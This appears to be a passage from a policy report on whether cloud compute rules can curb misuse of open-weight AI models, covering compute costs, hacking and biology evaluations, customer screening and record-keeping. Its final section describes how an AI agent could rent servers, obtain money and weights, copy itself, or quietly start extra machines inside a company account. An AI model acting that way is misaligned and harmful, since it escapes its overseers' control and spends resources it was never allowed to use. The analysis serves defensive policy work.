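| Training on the scale of GPT-4 | 10^25 | 7 million | $14 million |
| Training on the scale of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 350 million | $700 million |

The third row is a high estimate, because most models with a trillion parameters use only a small share of them for each token. Even if the customer repeated the first job 20 times to find the best settings, renting the chips would cost only $1,200. Collecting suitable data and hiring somebody who knows how to use it would probably cost more.

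When a customer only wants to run a model, the number of chips depends mainly on memory. A trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored as an 8-bit number, and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an eight-chip server has 640 gigabytes. The model fits on one server at 4 bits or two at 8 bits, with some memory left for the text it is processing. Renting that hardware costs $16 to $32 an hour. A Chinese company can rent 94 such servers before its provider needs a licence under the remote-access rule.

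Asking a model for advice takes very little computing. Inference needs about two operations per parameter for each token, a third as many as training. Someone who asked 50 questions a day for a year and got 2,000-token answers would use 36.5 million tokens. If a trillion-parameter model used every parameter for each token, the answers would take 7.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 50 H100-hours. This assumes the chips serve other people between questions, as they do when a company hosts the model and charges by the token.

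Many companies sell access to open-weight models, so the user may not have to rent chips at all. Some users can avoid the cloud completely by running models on their own chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year.

### How far open-weight models lag

The harm a small run can do depends largely on the model it starts from. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since the start of the year, the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

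For each day between 1 January and 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag was the number of days since that date. This test is lenient because an open-weight model can count as having caught up with a somewhat lower score, if the difference is within the margin of error. When Epoch required a higher score instead, the lag rose to six months.

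The true gap may be larger still, in part because leading companies keep some of their best models to themselves. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder to raise public scores. According to *How far behind are open models*, public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because some companies that host open-weight models run them badly, which lowers their scores on private tests.

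A lag of eight months would still be much shorter than the delay from a cap on training. In the earlier example, a company limited to 757 H100s needed about two and a half years to train a model with the dangerous capability if requirements fell by 10× a year. Someone who downloads a model only has to wait until a developer with more computing power publishes one with that capability.

Cloud rules could also delay misuse indirectly. Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. If losing rented chips slows these developers, everyone who relies on their models, including anyone who would misuse them, has to wait longer for new ones.

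The indirect effect may be modest. According to Epoch's data, training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training Zhipu's GLM-4.7 took 4.4 × 10^24. A company just below the US threshold could complete either training run at a single site in six or seven months. American companies also publish models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the rule does not restrict them.

### What the models can do: hacking

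The best evidence on misuse concerns hacking, partly because researchers can test it safely on simulated networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models from 2026 with earlier closed ones.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest tasks were suitable for someone like a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest for a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

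A longer test required the models to attack a simulated company network on their own. The attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten tries of up to 100 million tokens each. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse. AISI concludes that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

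These simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty, so the results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. When GLM-5.2 stalled, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or had trouble keeping to a long plan. But AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

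The comparison also leaves out the latest jump in frontier models' capabilities. In April, AISI saw unusually sharp improvements in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it does not claim that open-weight models will repeat this on the same schedule. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

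Later estimates are similar. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

Attempting an attack is cheap. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attack on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, at the developer's advertised prices, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The attack cost about $85 with the two Anthropic models.

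*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on real software, in an offline copy of the environment an attacker would face. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser in the source code before the updated browser reaches users. Anyone who can work out what a fix is for may be able to attack users who don't have it yet. For each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer.

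Each successful attack on Firefox cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, $1,000 would rent one eight-chip server for less than three days. But Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including experiments and preparation, so a beginner could not have got the same result for $1,000. They also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome, all of which failed. They reported an unpublished Firefox flaw that the latest attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it.

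There is less evidence about real attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. (An AI agent is a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as running programs and reading the results.) It is unclear how much the agents added to what human hackers would have achieved. Such models also help defenders. Zhipu claims its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

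### What the models can do: biology

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner and points to a smaller effect. The main experiment is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to carry out laboratory tasks resembling steps in producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

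About 5% of the group with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a small harm and a large benefit.

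Only about nine people finished the series, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completing it. The models it tested are now more than a year old, and its participants had no training. A biologist with some relevant experience might benefit more from a model, or might need it less. The trial is some evidence that practical skill was a bigger obstacle than information in 2025, but we can infer very little from it about the models of late 2026.

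### Ten customers among 100,000

A provider looking for the few small customers who intend harm could end up flagging mostly innocent ones, even with an accurate test. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of its 100,000 small customers are malicious, and that its test catches 90% of malicious customers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test would catch nine of the ten but also flag about 1,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one in 100 flagged customers would be malicious.

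The problem is how rare malicious customers are. If p is the share of customers who are malicious, s the share of them that the test catches and f the share of innocent customers it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Catching all ten malicious customers instead of nine would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct, because there would still be about 1,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 innocent customers.

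A large provider could investigate 1,000 customers once, which at five hours each would occupy about three people for a year. But a fine-tuning run can finish in an afternoon, so the provider would have to test its customers often. If it tested them every month and the errors were independent, it would flag around 11,400 innocent customers in a year.

It is also hard to see how a provider could build such a good test. The methods for telling training from inference would not help, because harmful and harmless fine-tuning involve the same steps. A poisoner fine-tuning a model could produce the same bill and power readings as a chemistry student fine-tuning one.

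The provider could learn more by reading customers' data, but this would seriously intrude on the other 99,990, and the data might not settle the matter, because a security company testing a client's network does much the same things as a criminal attacking it. Ament and colleagues reported that their attacks on Firefox did not trigger safeguards at any of the companies through which they used GLM-5.3. Those companies hosted the model, so they were better placed to notice the attacks than a provider that only rents out chips.

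None of this affects screening at the frontier, where a regulator has perhaps 20 customers and can examine every one. Egan and Heim acknowledged in 2023 that their scheme "would not capture all AI models being developed or used by malicious actors", and noted that some less advanced models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They thought that a threshold low enough to include every model would produce too much information to be useful and would burden the industry heavily. Smaller models, in their view, would need other safeguards, such as cooperation between government and industry against hackers, and intelligence work on known threats.

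### Identity checks and lists

A provider can check who its customers are without guessing what they intend. Egan and Heim suggest combining their scheme with the identity checks that President Trump ordered in 2021, so that every customer would get a light check and only the largest would face a full investigation. The rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have similarly covered foreign customers of any size.

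Light checks might discourage some people from renting chips under their own names. They would be less effective against anyone with a stolen identity, and they would not cover people who use their own hardware or a provider in a country without such checks. A government would need to decide whether the checks applied to companies that sell access to open-weight models by the token. If they didn't, a malicious user could buy a model's output instead of renting a server.

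Checking everyone can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Cloud companies have fewer customers and already collect payment details, so their costs should be much lower. The figure also covers far more than asking for a passport, but a simple identity rule could grow in a similar way once regulators expect companies to monitor customers and report suspicions.

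Providers can also check customers against lists of sanctioned people and organisations. Egan and Heim name the US Treasury's sanctions list, the Entity List and the countries an international anti-money-laundering body considers high-risk, which in August 2023 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. These checks avoid most of the base-rate problem, because a match on name, date of birth and nationality is strong evidence that the customer is the person on the list, and staff can quickly clear somebody who only shares a name.

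Sanctions lists can only stop people a government already knows about. A list might stop a known North Korean hacking group that carelessly used its own name, but it would not stop a first offender, and a skilled group would use somebody else's identity.

### Records for investigators

Records are probably the most useful thing a cloud provider can contribute against small-scale misuse. Heim and colleagues observe that records link computing to real people and help investigators after an incident. If police know which internet address an attack came from and when, they may need to check the records of only one customer account instead of 100,000.

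Heim and colleagues use precedents from other industries to show that governments often rely on private companies to collect information about their customers. Airlines have to verify passengers' identities and keep records on them, and some countries require telephone and internet companies to store information about customers' activities for a set period.

For small cloud customers, the records might include the customer's verified identity, the machines rented, the dates and the network addresses, but not the contents of the runs. The government would have to decide how long providers should keep the records. Longer storage would help with slow investigations but also give hackers and overreaching officials more to misuse.

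Records can prevent a first attack only by making some people afraid of getting caught. This limit matters more for a biological weapon, which might kill thousands of people at once, than for fraud, where police can arrest the offender before the next victim loses money. Records also do little against an attacker in a country that refuses to cooperate.

Cloud providers sometimes look for illegal content directly. Heim and colleagues point out that laws on child sexual abuse material require providers to detect and report it. One common method compares files with a database of known illegal images, so a match is strong evidence of a crime. A provider could recognise the file of a popular open-weight model in the same way, but the match would be very weak evidence of wrongdoing, because the model is legal and thousands of other customers have it.

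### Developers and physical materials

A developer that hosts its own model can prevent misuse better than a company that rents out chips, because the developer sees the questions and answers and can refuse requests, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI stresses that a developer permanently gives up most of these options when it publishes the weights. The decision to publish is therefore an important point of control. A developer or a government could require tests for dangerous capabilities before publication and delay the release if the results were bad.

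Rules on publishing model weights would affect far fewer organisations than checks on cloud customers, since only a handful of developers publish models near the frontier. But the leading ones are in China, outside the reach of American or British regulators. Publication also has benefits, and AISI mentions privacy, lower costs and some kinds of safety research that require access to the weights. It suggests combining several partial measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access, but doesn't claim that any current approach guarantees safety.

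AISI describes the present lag in hacking ability as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Delaying publication would give them more time. Anthropic and OpenAI have programmes that give defenders early access for this purpose. Ament and colleagues recommend shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, for example by keeping fixes private until the update is ready. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but the attacks on Firefox took less than two days.

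An attacker needs materials and equipment as well as advice to make a biological weapon. A company that makes DNA can check whether an order matches a dangerous sequence, and a match is a much more specific warning sign than the rental of eight chips. The check works whether the customer got advice from a rented model, a laptop or a textbook. It can miss customers who use suppliers that don't take part, or who find a way to avoid ordering anything recognisable. Hacking has no equivalent physical step, so defence against it depends more on fixing software.

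### Many agents at once

Some misuse requires much more inference than asking a model questions for a year. An attacker might want thousands of agents to search different companies' networks for flaws, or to exchange personal messages with a million fraud victims.

More inference can also make a single agent more capable. The Decoder describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, with two million tokens per task, succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, it had the same success rate on tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours. Limiting an attacker's computing could therefore reduce what the attacker achieves even if the attacker already has the model.

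The amounts are still small by the standards of the US rule. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts at $46 each, the cost of AISI's attempts with GLM-5.2, would spend $46,000. If all of it went on chips at $2 an hour, it would pay for 23,000 H100-hours, or 137 H100s for a week. To keep 758 H100s busy, the attacker would need about 5,500 attempts a week, at a cost of around $250,000.

A provider would notice a customer of that size, but the customer could plausibly claim to be running a popular chatbot. Classifying workloads would only confirm that the chips were doing inference. Connections to many unrelated networks or complaints from victims might reveal the attacker, but these signs come from the attack itself, so the provider would usually see them after the damage had begun.

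An attacker can spread inference across providers much more easily than a developer can spread a training run. Separate agents can work for hours without exchanging data, so 20 small accounts may serve an attacker as well as one large one. Egan and Heim left large-scale inference out of their 2023 proposal and suggested that governments might need to oversee it later.

Cloud limits therefore matter most for attackers who need a very large amount of inference quickly. Attackers who can afford this are more likely to be states or large criminal groups, which may have their own chips.

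### AI agents that rent computing power

The customer might also be an AI agent renting chips for itself. Egan and Heim suggest identity checks for this case. They compare such an agent to a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself to new machines.

The agent would need money as well as an account. Renting two eight-chip servers for a combined $32 an hour costs about $280,000 a year, so an agent based on a trillion-parameter model would need a steady income, stolen funds or somebody else's account. A smaller model would cost less to run but would probably be less able to keep itself going. The agent would also need a copy of its own weights. Open-weight models can be downloaded, but a closed model's weights would have to be stolen from its developer.

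In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides this problem into parts such as obtaining money and computing power, copying the weights and keeping the copy running. The best models of early 2025 could do many of the parts separately, including starting machines at cloud providers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of spreading by themselves. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is better evidence of which steps are difficult than of what the models of late 2026 can do.

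Identity checks are better suited to stopping AI agents from renting servers than to stopping human misuse. A malicious person can pass a check using their real identity, because the provider cannot verify intentions, whereas an AI agent has no legal identity of its own. But the checks would have to cover customers who rent only one or two servers.

Even then, they would miss an agent that was already working inside a legitimate account. Companies increasingly let agents start and stop rented machines, and an agent with that permission could start a few extra ones in the company's name. Spending limits would help, as would requiring a person to approve each new server. Without these controls, the customer might learn about the extra machines only from the next bill. Heim and colleagues list shutting down worm-like AI systems among the things a provider could do, but a provider can do this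 only on its own machines. If the agent had already copied itself to another company's servers, that company would have to find and shut down the copy.
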